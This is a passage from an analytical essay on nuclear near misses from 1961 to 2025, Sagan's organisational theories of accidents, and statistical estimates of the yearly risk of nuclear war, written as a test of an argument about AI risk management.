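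Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern that an attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. But NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts, so its staff saw clear screens while bomber crews ran to their aircraft. The same thing happened three days later, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault.

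Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to starting a nuclear war. That conclusion is fair for June 1980 if closeness is measured by the barriers still in place. The sensors did not depend on the faulty chip, no one convened a missile attack conference, and the bombers would have needed further orders to go anywhere. But the senators also noted an "air of confusion" after officers had dismissed the data, and asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack that began with stray signals.

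Other critics doubted that the barriers would hold in worse conditions. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument Burr summarises, pointed out that officers might have reacted much more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or there had been a serious crisis. He also thought that blaming chips and tapes let officials avoid admitting that the organisation was at fault. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote privately that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter after the November alarm, worried mainly by press reports that no senior American official had known of it at the time. Pentagon officials drafted a reply rejecting his complaint as "inaccurate and unacceptable".

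The sources conflict even on the date of one false alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the middle of the night telling him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter when another call cancelled the warning. Burr, following the memoirs of the former official Robert Gates, dates this to November 1979, while Lewis and colleagues date it to June 1980. If the 2s in the missile count were spurious, that would fit the later date, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which would fit the earlier one.

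### Petrov and Able Archer, 1983

Soviet–American relations were at their worst in two decades in the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported five American missiles. He was supposed to pass the warning up at once, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes in which to retaliate. Petrov thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the operators could see no exhaust trails. He reported a false alarm, and was proved right when nothing had landed after another 15 to 20 minutes. He later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting towards the satellite.

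The dispute is about what would have happened if Petrov had followed the procedure. Lewis and colleagues write that his decision ensured that no launch could follow from the error, but accept that someone further up might have reached the same conclusion. Specialists on Soviet forces argue that Moscow did not rely on satellites alone and would have looked for confirmation from ground radars, which would have shown nothing. Most of what is known about Petrov's thinking that night comes from interviews he gave years later. His decision was one safeguard that worked, and there were probably others after it, but it is unknown how those would have performed with a sick and suspicious leader in the Kremlin.

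Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise from 7 to 11 November in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence was already running a large operation, RYAN, to look for signs of a surprise attack, and Soviet planners thought an attacker might use an exercise as cover. The National Security Archive (2013) found at least four elements that earlier exercises had not included. Lewis and colleagues list several things that could have alarmed an observer, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers under radio silence and a move to wartime headquarters. Robert McFarlane, President Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, had worried about how Moscow would see the exercise, and the planners kept Reagan out of it.

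The feared path is that Soviet leaders take the exercise for a real attack and strike first. Evidence about the first step points both ways:

- In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed intelligence for the White House, concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Its report became public when the National Security Archive (2015) won its release after 12 years. The board thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, as a passage that the National Security Archive quotes makes clear.
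- An American intelligence estimate of 1984 held that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict.
- General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff, said that there was never a war scare at its headquarters. Another general, Ivan Yesin, recalled that they knew it was an exercise but could not fully exclude a real strike.

Each side had reasons to slant its account. The State Department asked for a sanitised version of the 1984 estimate to show allies, some of whom were about to accept new American missiles. Retired Soviet generals may not want to admit to panic. An editorial note in an official American history records that intelligence assessments differed and changed over time. Moscow has released no papers from its Politburo or General Staff that would settle the matter.

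During Able Archer, some Soviet units went on higher alert, including aircraft in Eastern Europe. When American intelligence noticed this, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. His advice probably mattered, because a frightened Soviet analyst would have been looking for that kind of response. Able Archer is therefore a plausible near miss, but the most important step, that Soviet leaders feared an attack, remains unproven.

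### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It was larger than those Norway had launched before, and on radar it looked much like a missile from an American Trident submarine. Russian officers feared that it was a single missile meant to explode at high altitude, which could blind their radars before a larger attack. Within minutes, President Boris Yeltsin had the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch. He talked by phone with his military chief for several minutes until tracking showed that the rocket would land outside Russia.

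The Russian military said that Norway had given no precise time for the launch. Norway's letter of 21 December 1994 gave the launch site, the landing zone and a window of almost four weeks, since the launch depended on the weather. Apparently nobody passed the letter on to the radar operators. So the radars worked properly, but Norway's advance notice failed as a safeguard because of a routine administrative lapse.

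Yeltsin's level of worry is harder to judge. He announced the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time, which some analysts took for bravado. Relations with the West were fairly good and there was only one rocket, so he had little reason to believe that war had begun. It is still disturbing that an alarm over a civilian launch reached the president, when none of the false alarms in the United States in 1979 and 1980 had done so.

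### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have had crises that were frightening without a false alarm. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil in Kashmir. President Bill Clinton told the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that Pakistan's army was preparing its nuclear weapons, and Sharif later claimed that he had known nothing of it. The army chief, Pervez Musharraf, maintained that Sharif had known all about the incursion. After an attack on India's parliament in December 2001, the two countries kept about a million soldiers at high readiness for ten months. Lewis and colleagues credit American mediation with ending both crises and cite a warning that mediation may fail in the next one.

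On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which landed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India took two days to admit the mistake and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, but in August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan had tracked the missile, and according to press reports it prepared a retaliatory strike but held back because a lone missile seemed odd. Pakistani officials did not deny that they had been alarmed or that they had held back. A path to nuclear war would have required Pakistan to retaliate with conventional weapons and the fighting to escalate from there, so several barriers remained. But India's launch controls failed, and India didn't use the telephone line between the two armies to explain.

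The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came closer to a nuclear-armed state's most sensitive sites. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir in April, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May. On 10 May it hit several air bases, including Nur Khan, which is near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials said the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority that controls those weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it had met. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

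President Donald Trump has said that American mediation prevented a nuclear war between India and Pakistan in May 2025, while India says that officers of the two armies arranged the ceasefire directly. Neither government has published evidence that anyone prepared a nuclear weapon. The crisis could still have turned nuclear if Pakistan had read India's attacks on its air bases as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces, and come under pressure to use them before losing them. Pakistan has long kept its thresholds for nuclear use vague to discourage such attacks. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general, once named the loss of a large part of Pakistan's territory as one of four situations that would lead to nuclear use, but he didn't say how large. Since India didn't try to take territory and both sides stopped within days, outsiders learned little from the crisis about where the thresholds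 are.

The table sets out the barriers in each case, leaving aside those that the sequence never reached.

| Event | Barriers that failed | Barriers that held |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Arming pins, timers, batteries, impact sensor | Cockpit arming switch |
| B-59, 1962 | Notice of the depth charges, radio contact | Arkhipov's persuasion, if Orlov is right |
| U-2 over Siberia, 1962 | Navigation, central control of the fighters' nuclear missiles | Maultsby's return, the pilots' discipline |
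| Tactical warheads in Cuba, 1962 | American intelligence | Kennedy's decision not to invade |
| NORAD test data, 1979 | Separation of tests from live warnings | Direct checks of satellites and radars |
| NORAD chip, 1980 | Checks on outgoing messages | Direct sensor data, officers' judgement |
| Petrov, 1983 | Satellite system's rejection of false signals | Petrov's judgement |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Reassurance of Moscow before the exercise | Restraint on both sides; Soviet fear unproven |
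| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Delivery of the notice, radar identification | Tracking, Yeltsin's decision to wait |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Launch procedures, prompt explanation | Pakistan's restraint |
| India–Pakistan fighting, 2025 | Deterrence of strikes on sensitive bases | Limits on the fighting, ceasefire |

### How Chatham House chose its cases

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases in which, in their view, governments or officers contemplated nuclear use and nearly resorted to it through misjudgement or misperception. They left out weapon accidents such as Goldsboro. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because it escalated through deliberate manoeuvring rather than error. They sorted the cases by cause, and the largest group, with five cases, involves the escalation of a conflict. The rest include espionage, technical faults, a misread exercise and a loss of control over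 weapons. Four of the 13 cases date from October and November 1962.

Some less familiar cases are weak near misses by the barrier test. In November 1962 British and American intelligence officers in Moscow received a telephone signal that their spy Oleg Penkovsky was to use if a Soviet attack was imminent. He had been under arrest for weeks. The British officer guessed this and told nobody, while the American passed the signal on to superiors, who checked it. Even if both had believed it, many steps would have remained before anyone launched a weapon. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, but the proposal failed at the first barrier when Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. The evidence for this is testimony that aides gave decades later.

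The attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 raises a different problem, because it's clear which barrier failed but nobody has described a reason for the plotters to launch anything. They cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev and took his nuclear briefcase, and the defence minister, who was one of them, put the armed forces on higher readiness. Commanders later said there had been no danger of losing control of the weapons.

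Lewis and colleagues' main finding is that the chance of inadvertent nuclear use had been higher than widely believed. They based this judgement on the cases and did not calculate a probability. They also found that most cases happened when tension was already high, that military exercises in such periods add to the danger, and that hotlines work only when a trusted person answers. They gave the most weight to individuals, who on several occasions "saved the day", often by disobeying the rules.

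That last finding partly reflects how Lewis and colleagues chose their cases. They were looking for human judgement in the face of error and dropped Berlin because it didn't fit, so their collection will be full of people whose judgement mattered. The kind of judgement also varied. Petrov departed from his instructions, and so did the British officer in Moscow. Arkhipov, on the account they accept, gave or withheld a consent that the rules required. The NORAD officers followed their training and compared one source of data with another. Disaster was averted in some cases by rules that require a second opinion and in others by people who broke rules, which matters for judging how much of the escape was luck.

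### What is missing from the record

The list is certainly incomplete, and some gaps may never close. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter of a false alert on 28 May 1980, but the public didn't learn of it until Burr published the memo in 2012, and its details are still secret. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers, and its spokesmen could only estimate two or three a year. On the Soviet side, General Valery Yarynich, who worked on nuclear command, described false alarms as frequent. Only Petrov's is famous, and that is because he eventually talked about it.

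The gaps in the record are also uneven. Of the 13 Chatham House cases, nine involve the Soviet Union, Russia or the United States. American records are the fullest because Americans can demand their release, and Lewis and colleagues warn against mistaking this openness for carelessness. They found no reported near miss for China, but they did find that the defence minister Lin Biao put its forces on alert during the 1969 crisis with the Soviet Union, and that Beijing later claimed he had acted without authority. In 1999 and 2001 American officials tried to call China on a hotline during crises and couldn't get through. There are no official records on Israel's nuclear command, only interviews. The record for Pakistan consists of competing accounts by Sharif and Musharraf, and the record for North Korea is mostly speculation.

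Secrecy makes the known number of near misses too low and makes the United States look more accident-prone than states that publish nothing. If those states have had as many false alarms as NORAD, most of the record is missing, including the records of the countries whose warning systems and command arrangements outsiders know least about.

The known cases can also look more dangerous than they were. Journalists and campaigners have reasons to prefer dramatic accounts, and the famous versions of B-59 and Petrov go beyond the evidence. Officials have reason to play events down, and their first accounts of the 1979 alarm concealed how high in the government it had gone. Correcting for both missing cases and exaggeration would probably give a longer list on which several of the best-known events look less close to war than their reputation suggests. It would not help with events that are still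 unknown to the people at risk, as the tactical warheads in Cuba were for thirty years.

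## Whether good management or luck prevented nuclear war

People who know the same near misses draw opposite conclusions from them. Sharon Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* (2023), describes the usual conclusion as a belief that deterrence fails "safe", meaning that when something goes wrong, calmer judgment prevails, technical safeguards work and leaders choose not to launch. She finds better support for the view that the escapes were largely coincidental. The reassuring argument about AI depends on the usual conclusion, because its third premise is that management rather than chance prevented nuclear war.

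### What counts as luck

Whether an escape was lucky depends on what caused it, not on how likely the disaster was. A driver who runs a red light at three in the morning will probably come to no harm, but only because no other car happens to be crossing. A collision is much more likely when a child runs into the road, but a driver who brakes in time avoids it by controlling the car. Similarly, a low probability of nuclear war in a given year would not show that anyone was managing the risk well.

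Nuclear luck is the part of the avoidance of nuclear war for which no person, procedure or device deserves credit. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2020) set out to give nuclear luck its first distinctive definition, because military and political leaders had long acknowledged it but scholars had not accounted for it. He defines it somewhat differently, in terms of control practices, which are the procedures, devices and training that people use to keep nuclear weapons from exploding against their wishes. By his definition, an unwanted explosion was avoided by luck if control practices did not prevent it, either because something independent of them prevented it or because they failed and their failure helped prevent it.

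The two definitions differ on whether Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 was luck. Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported a warning as a false alarm when his instructions were to pass it up. He deserves personal credit, so on the narrower definition his decision was not luck. Pelopidas would count it as luck, because a departure from the organisation's procedure is not a success of that procedure. Both definitions count it as luck that Petrov was on duty, since nobody had chosen him for that shift on the grounds that he was likely to doubt the computer. Weiner quotes him as saying "they were lucky it was me on shift that night".

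Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, treats luck as the gap in risk management, where a danger slips past the managers and something outside their calculations keeps it from escalating. He objects to researchers who treat luck as a probability, because nobody can calculate the chance of something they have not thought of. That seems right, but it shows only that nobody knows how often things would have gone wrong, not that there is no fact about it.

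### Running 1945 to 2026 again

If history from August 1945 to 2026 were run a thousand times, in what share of the runs would a nuclear war happen, and what would start it? Every run starts with the same governments, and they build the same weapons and safety devices. Small accidents differ, such as the weather over Siberia, the duty rosters, which computer chip fails and when, and which officer sails on which submarine.

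If war comes in 5 runs out of 1,000, the accidents hardly mattered. If it comes in 600, the people alive today are lucky. But that share alone doesn't measure what management did. To find that out, the experiment needs another thousand runs without the safeguards: no locks on the weapons, no second sensor to check the first, no rule that several officers must agree. Two sets of invented results show how much difference this makes:

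- War comes in 900 runs without safeguards and 600 with them. Management prevented 300 wars, and anyone in a peaceful run was still lucky.
- War comes in 6 runs without safeguards and 5 with them. Nobody needed much luck, but the safeguards did very little either. Perhaps the leaders never had much reason to fight.

So management and luck do not divide a fixed amount of credit between them. Both may have mattered a great deal, or neither.

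The causes of the wars matter too. If nearly all of them start in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, avoiding crises like it would remove most of the danger. If they start in hundreds of unrelated ways, no single fix would help much.

It is also hard to say what counts as a small accident. Kennedy won the 1960 election by little more than 100,000 votes out of nearly 69 million. If we imagine rerunning history with different weather on election day, that could also change who decides what to do about Cuba, and in 1962 several of Kennedy's advisers wanted an air strike. Anyone who credits the peaceful end of that crisis to good management, in the sense of Kennedy's caution, is taking the result of a very close election as given.

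War games are a crude way to rerun a crisis with different people making the decisions, but their results conflict. Reid Pauly (2018), who studied declassified American games from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, found that senior players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Yet Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game, ended in an all-out nuclear exchange.

### The case for luck

Some of the people who managed the Cuban crisis thought afterwards that luck had saved them. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, argued against this for years, as Kalanyos notes, but in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* he said that luck had prevented nuclear war. By then he knew that there had been tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis.

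Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who advised Kennedy during the crisis, put the outcome down to "plain dumb luck" in a 1969 article for *Esquire*, long before McNamara reached a similar verdict. But Acheson had urged Kennedy to bomb the missile sites and had lost the argument. He thought the blockade was a bad gamble that happened to work. McNamara was talking about events that had escaped the leaders' control, so Acheson's remark does not really corroborate his.

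Kalanyos also lists General Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, and Nikolai Leonov, who was responsible for Cuba at the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. This testimony carries some weight because officials normally gain by taking credit for a success. But it can't settle the matter, because each of them saw only part of a single run of history.

The better evidence for luck comes from incidents whose outcome depended on one person or a chance event. By one account, Vasili Arkhipov talked the captain of the submarine B-59 out of firing a nuclear torpedo. He was chief of staff of the group of four submarines and could have sailed on any of them. The Soviet fighters chasing an American spy plane over Siberia had to turn back for fuel. No one had planned Arkhipov's presence on B-59 or the fighters' lack of fuel as a safeguard.

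Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that people are overconfident about controlling nuclear crises because they have failed to learn from earlier ones. He studied how French officials experienced and later interpreted the Cuban crisis because he thinks some sources of this overconfidence are especially strong in France. One source is the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders and that fear automatically makes them careful. Someone who believes this will take any crisis that ended peacefully as proof of it, whatever actually prevented war. Pelopidas also blames the habit of deducing from theory how crises work instead of using archives to find out what happened. He worried that the last senior witness of the Cuban crisis had died, leaving nobody in authority who remembered it.

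People who credit luck with preventing nuclear war sometimes overstate their case. Weiner writes that another officer in Petrov's place would probably have started a nuclear war by telephoning his commander. Such a call is plausible, and its absence may have been luck, but the ground radars and Petrov's superiors were further safeguards against war.

### The case for management

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais has replied most directly to the claim that luck prevented nuclear war, which he rejects. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 episodes that people have described as nuclear close calls, 12 of them technical incidents, and graded them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful. According to *The past and future of nuclear deterrence*, Nonfiction.fr's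 review of his later book, he also believes that possessing the weapons helped to preserve peace. Someone who rejects that belief could still accept his reading of the incidents.

The reasoning that supports him is familiar in engineering. Engineers install several barriers because they expect some to fail. The cockpit switch that kept a hydrogen bomb from exploding at Goldsboro in 1961 was there to prevent such an explosion. So when only one barrier out of five holds, the design may be working as intended.

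The American warning system's figures support this reading. Its officers held several thousand conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and only four brought in senior officers. Anyone who hears only about those four will think the system went from one alarm to the next, when it also sorted thousands of signals correctly. Faults that a barrier stops early rarely become widely known. Secrecy, however, can hide serious close calls, and Bennett treats the public list as only a lower bound on the danger.

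Tertrais's case depends heavily on leaders' prudence, which is hard to judge apart from the outcome because leaders who avoided a war look careful for having avoided it. Kennedy's caution about invading Cuba is evidence of prudence, since he showed it under pressure from his military chiefs. But he was not managing the risk from the weapons that made an invasion so dangerous, because he didn't know about them.

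Perhaps caution is so common that it makes no difference who is on duty. In a 2019 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, one analyst argued that deterrence theory, diplomacy and arms control do not explain what Arkhipov and Petrov did, and credited a sense of "human connectedness". If nearly everyone has that sense, most officers in their place would have made the same choice. Petrov doubted this, saying later that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that the others were trained to obey.

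### Sagan's test of two theories

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the American political scientist Scott Sagan, remains the most careful attempt to settle the question with evidence. It compares two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology.

High reliability theory holds that well-designed and well-run organisations can operate hazardous systems with almost no serious accidents. It came mainly from a group at Berkeley around Todd La Porte, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Sagan also counted Wildavsky, and Morone and Woodhouse, among its proponents.

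The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory after the accident at Three Mile Island. Some systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways operators can't foresee. Some are also tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare. Sagan added that organisations have conflicting interests, including an interest in hiding mistakes.

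| Safety measure | High reliability theory | Normal accidents theory, with Sagan's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders put safety first | Brings the money and attention that safety needs | Safety still competes with other goals, such as readiness for war |
| Backup systems | Make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Add complexity, can hide faults and can cause accidents |
| Discipline and constant training | Produce correct responses in the field | Can't prepare people for events that nobody imagined |
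| Learning from mistakes | Improves safety over time | Suffers when people fear blame and report inaccurately |

Sagan chose American nuclear command because it was a hard case for Perrow's theory. Its leaders badly wanted to avoid an accident, money was plentiful, and the staff were disciplined and isolated from civilian life. High reliability theory should fit this case better than any other, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. If the archives still showed serious failures, that would be strong evidence against high reliability theory.

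Safeguards against accidental nuclear war sometimes failed. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, signaling that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

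Three days later, operators at a radar station were running a test tape that simulated a missile launched from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They reported an attack on Florida. The overlapping radars that should have checked the report were not operating, and the alarm ended when the expected time of impact passed without an explosion. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service improvised a way around safeguards against unauthorised launch.

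Sagan's most original example is a bomber that the Air Force kept flying near Thule, Greenland, as a backup to the early-warning radar there. If contact with the base was lost, the crew could check whether the radar still existed. A bomber on this mission crashed near the base in 1968. If it had hit the base, it could have cut communications and perhaps set off the conventional explosives in its bombs, producing the same signs as the Soviet attack it was there to rule out.

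Strategic Air Command's bombers flew around 20 million miles on alert during the crisis and its aftermath without a reported accident, which is evidence for good management. Sagan still concluded that the record fitted normal accidents theory better. He thought individual common sense, events outside the organisation and good fortune were much of the reason disaster was avoided, although Kalanyos notes that he didn't want to overstate the role of luck.

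La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said his own group had described how certain organisations achieved good safety records, and had never claimed that any organisation could be sure of avoiding accidents. This is a fair defence of the Berkeley research, but it doesn't support the reassuring argument about AI, which depends on the nuclear managers having been reliable.

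A more damaging objection is that both theories are consistent with what Sagan found, which was faults and alarms but no accidental war. Perrow's theory doesn't specify when an accident will happen, so another peaceful year can't refute it. Someone who accepts high reliability theory can count every contained fault as a success. Unless there is a way to interpret near misses that doesn't depend on war having been avoided, the archives can't provide evidence for one theory over the other.

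### What decides between the two readings

In judging whether management or luck prevented war, it can also help to know whether the remaining barriers were independent of one another. The sensors that contradicted NORAD's faulty chip in June 1980 were independent. During the test-tape alarm in 1962, the only remaining check was to wait and see whether the predicted explosion occurred. Waiting works if a government is willing to absorb a first strike, but it offers no protection under a launch-on-warning policy.

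It also matters whether people prevented the disaster by following the procedure or by breaking it, because others in their position would probably follow it too but might not break it. The argument that designers put people in the system to exercise judgement would be convincing if the organisation had then taught others to do what Petrov did, but his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. Breaking the rules can also create the danger, as it did at Malmstrom.

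Finally, it matters whether anyone corrected the flaw afterwards. An organisation that repairs each fault becomes safer with every near miss, so its first escapes may be luck even if later ones are due to good management. The American record is uneven. Simulated attack data caused a false warning in 1962 and again, at a much larger scale, in 1979. NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site. The 1961 Goldsboro crash showed the danger of flying bombers on alert with hydrogen bombs on board, but the Air Force didn't end those flights until the Thule crash in 1968.

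| Event | Were the remaining barriers independent? | What stopped it | Did anyone fix the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Doubtful: a short circuit might have bypassed the last switch | A device working as designed | Alert flights continued until 1968 |
| Test tape and satellite, 1962 | No: overlapping radars were off | The time of impact passed | Test data caused another alarm in 1979 |
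| NORAD chip, 1980 | Yes: satellites and radars | Procedure | Yes, after a second alarm three days later |
| Petrov, 1983 | Partly: ground radars could have checked | A departure from procedure | Reportedly, by adding a check from another satellite |

By these tests, the 1980 alarm is fairly good evidence of management and the 1962 alarm is evidence of luck. The incidents in between are harder to classify, partly because Soviet records are thin. This is enough to reject the premise that management alone prevented nuclear war. A more modest premise is still plausible, that management closed off some paths to war and improved with practice. How reassuring that is depends on how dangerous the remaining paths were.

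## What 81 years without nuclear war says about the yearly risk

Few people dispute the second premise of the reassuring argument, that humanity has gone 81 years without a nuclear war. How reassuring this is depends on how likely it would have been if the risk had been high, which we can estimate roughly with simple arithmetic.

Let p be the chance that a nuclear war starts in a given year. Suppose for now that p is the same every year and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance that no nuclear war starts in a given year is 1 − p, so the chance of 81 such years in a row is (1 − p)⁸¹. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 81 years if p stays the same.

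| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of war in the next 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 33% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 3% | 8% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1%, the world would have had slightly worse than even odds of avoiding one for 81 years, so that would not have required remarkable luck. But the same risk would make a war in the next 81 years more likely than not. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore consistent with expecting one within the lifetime of a child born today.

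### Evidence against high risks only

If the risk of nuclear war were p every year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would be (1 − p)⁸¹. That chance is 5% when p is about 3.6%, which statisticians call the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk. If the yearly risk had been any higher, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would have been less than 5%. This doesn't mean that the true risk has a 95% chance of being below 3.6%.

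The record sets no matching lower limit, because a yearly risk of zero would always produce 81 years without nuclear war. A run this long is 28 times as likely with a yearly risk of 1% as with 5%, so anyone who thought the two equally plausible in 1945 should now strongly favour 1%. But it is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, and hardly more likely at 0.01% than at 0.1%. Counting years without war therefore can't settle whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. The record shows only that the risk was not very high, which is not enough for the reassuring argument, since that depends on the risk having been low.

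A single best estimate requires an assumption about which risks were plausible before any evidence came in. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. It follows that after n trials in which an event happened s times, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no nuclear wars in 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2%. On the same assumption, the chance of another 81 years without one is 82/163, or about 50%. If the yearly risk were fixed at 1.2%, that chance would be only 37%. Laplace's method gives a higher figure because it treats the risk as unknown, so each further year without war lowers the estimate.

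His starting assumption is strange for nuclear war because it treats a yearly risk between 50% and 51% as no less plausible than one below 1%. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different neutral starting point, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and halves the estimate from 1.2% to 0.6%. No fact about nuclear weapons favours either assumption.

### Years that differ and affect one another

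Both assumptions behind this arithmetic are false. The risk can't have been constant, since only the United States had nuclear weapons for the first four years. When the risk varies, the chance of avoiding nuclear war depends almost entirely on the sum of the yearly risks, so the record limits the average risk but doesn't show which years were more dangerous. If the risk was 20% in 1962 and 0.5% in every other year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war was 54%. A steady risk equal to the average, about 0.74% a year, gives nearly the same chance.

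Someone who believes that the end of the Cold War fundamentally changed the risk should count only the 35 years since 1991, which raises the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk from 3.6% to about 8%. Leaving out the Cold War weakens the evidence for safety, even though those years were probably more dangerous, because there are fewer years without nuclear war to count.

The risk in one year also depends on what happened in earlier years. The failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 helped cause the missile crisis of 1962, and the fear that crisis caused probably made the American and Soviet governments more careful afterwards. If dangerous years come in clusters, 81 years amount to fewer than 81 separate tests.

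Scouras notes that if the yearly risk stays constant and above zero, the chance of eventual nuclear use approaches 100%, however small the risk is. But if the risk falls fast enough, the chance doesn't approach 100%. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and drops by a fiftieth of its value every year, the chance that a war ever happens is only about 39%. Whether people can keep nuclear weapons indefinitely without a nuclear war therefore depends less on how large the risk is now than on whether they can keep reducing it.

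### Adding the near misses

Another method uses the crises as well as the lack of a war:

yearly risk = crises per year × chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war

Suppose there have been five serious crises in 81 years. If each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the yearly risk was about 0.3%, and the chance of escaping all five was 77%. If each had a one-in-three chance, the yearly risk was about 2%, and the chance of escaping all five was 13%. That would be lucky, but not unlikely enough to rule out the higher risk.

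The peaceful endings of the five crises are only weak evidence of how dangerous a crisis is. The same one-in-twenty test that gave 3.6% for a year gives 45% for a crisis, so five peaceful endings can't rule out a nearly even chance of nuclear war in each crisis.

A longer list of crises doesn't help much either. With 13 crises instead of five, the upper limit on the chance of war per crisis falls from 45% to about 21%, but the estimated number of crises per year rises. Multiplying the limit per crisis by the number of crises per year gives an upper limit of 2.8% a year with five crises and 3.3% with 13, close to the 3.6% from counting years. The same list of near misses can alarm one reader and reassure another because each entry is an occasion when war could have started but didn't. To learn more than counting years already shows, people need to know how close each crisis came to nuclear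 war.

### Hellman's teetering coin

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter in the 2021 book that Scouras edited, the electrical engineer Martin Hellman tries to extract that information. He compares each year since 1955, which he takes as the start of the era of nuclear deterrence, to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row leave the chance of heads very uncertain, but how the coin behaved also matters. If every toss had immediately landed on tails, that would suggest a heavily weighted coin. A toss that teetered on its edge before falling on tails suggests that heads was a real possibility, and Hellman thinks the coin teetered in 1962.

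His method, probabilistic risk assessment, comes from engineering. It breaks a catastrophe that has not happened into a chain of steps, some of which have happened, and estimates the chance of each. He illustrates it with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a tyre burst, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire that brought the plane down. Before the crash, Concorde's tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Nobody had seen the last two steps, the fire and the crash, but engineers could have estimated their chances from fires on other aircraft.

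For nuclear war, Hellman suggests estimating the unseen steps from war games and from failures of conventional deterrence, such as the outbreak of the First World War. He also uses single decisions, such as a British general's refusal in Kosovo in 1999 to follow an American general's order because he feared it would start a fight with Russian troops. One of the two thought the risk worth taking, so Hellman suggests 50% as a first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed. The analogy with Concorde is poor here because engineers had many burst tyres to study, and one disagreement between two generals is very little evidence about what other generals would do.

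His overall estimate doesn't depend on these details. He puts the risk of a major nuclear war "on the order of" 1% a year, meaning roughly between a third of a percent and 3%. He settles on 1% because he thinks 10% is too high, given that the world survived 66 years, and 0.1% is too low. At 0.1%, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war became likely. With one crisis like Cuba every 66 years, there would be about 15 in that time, and he doubts that the world would survive them all.

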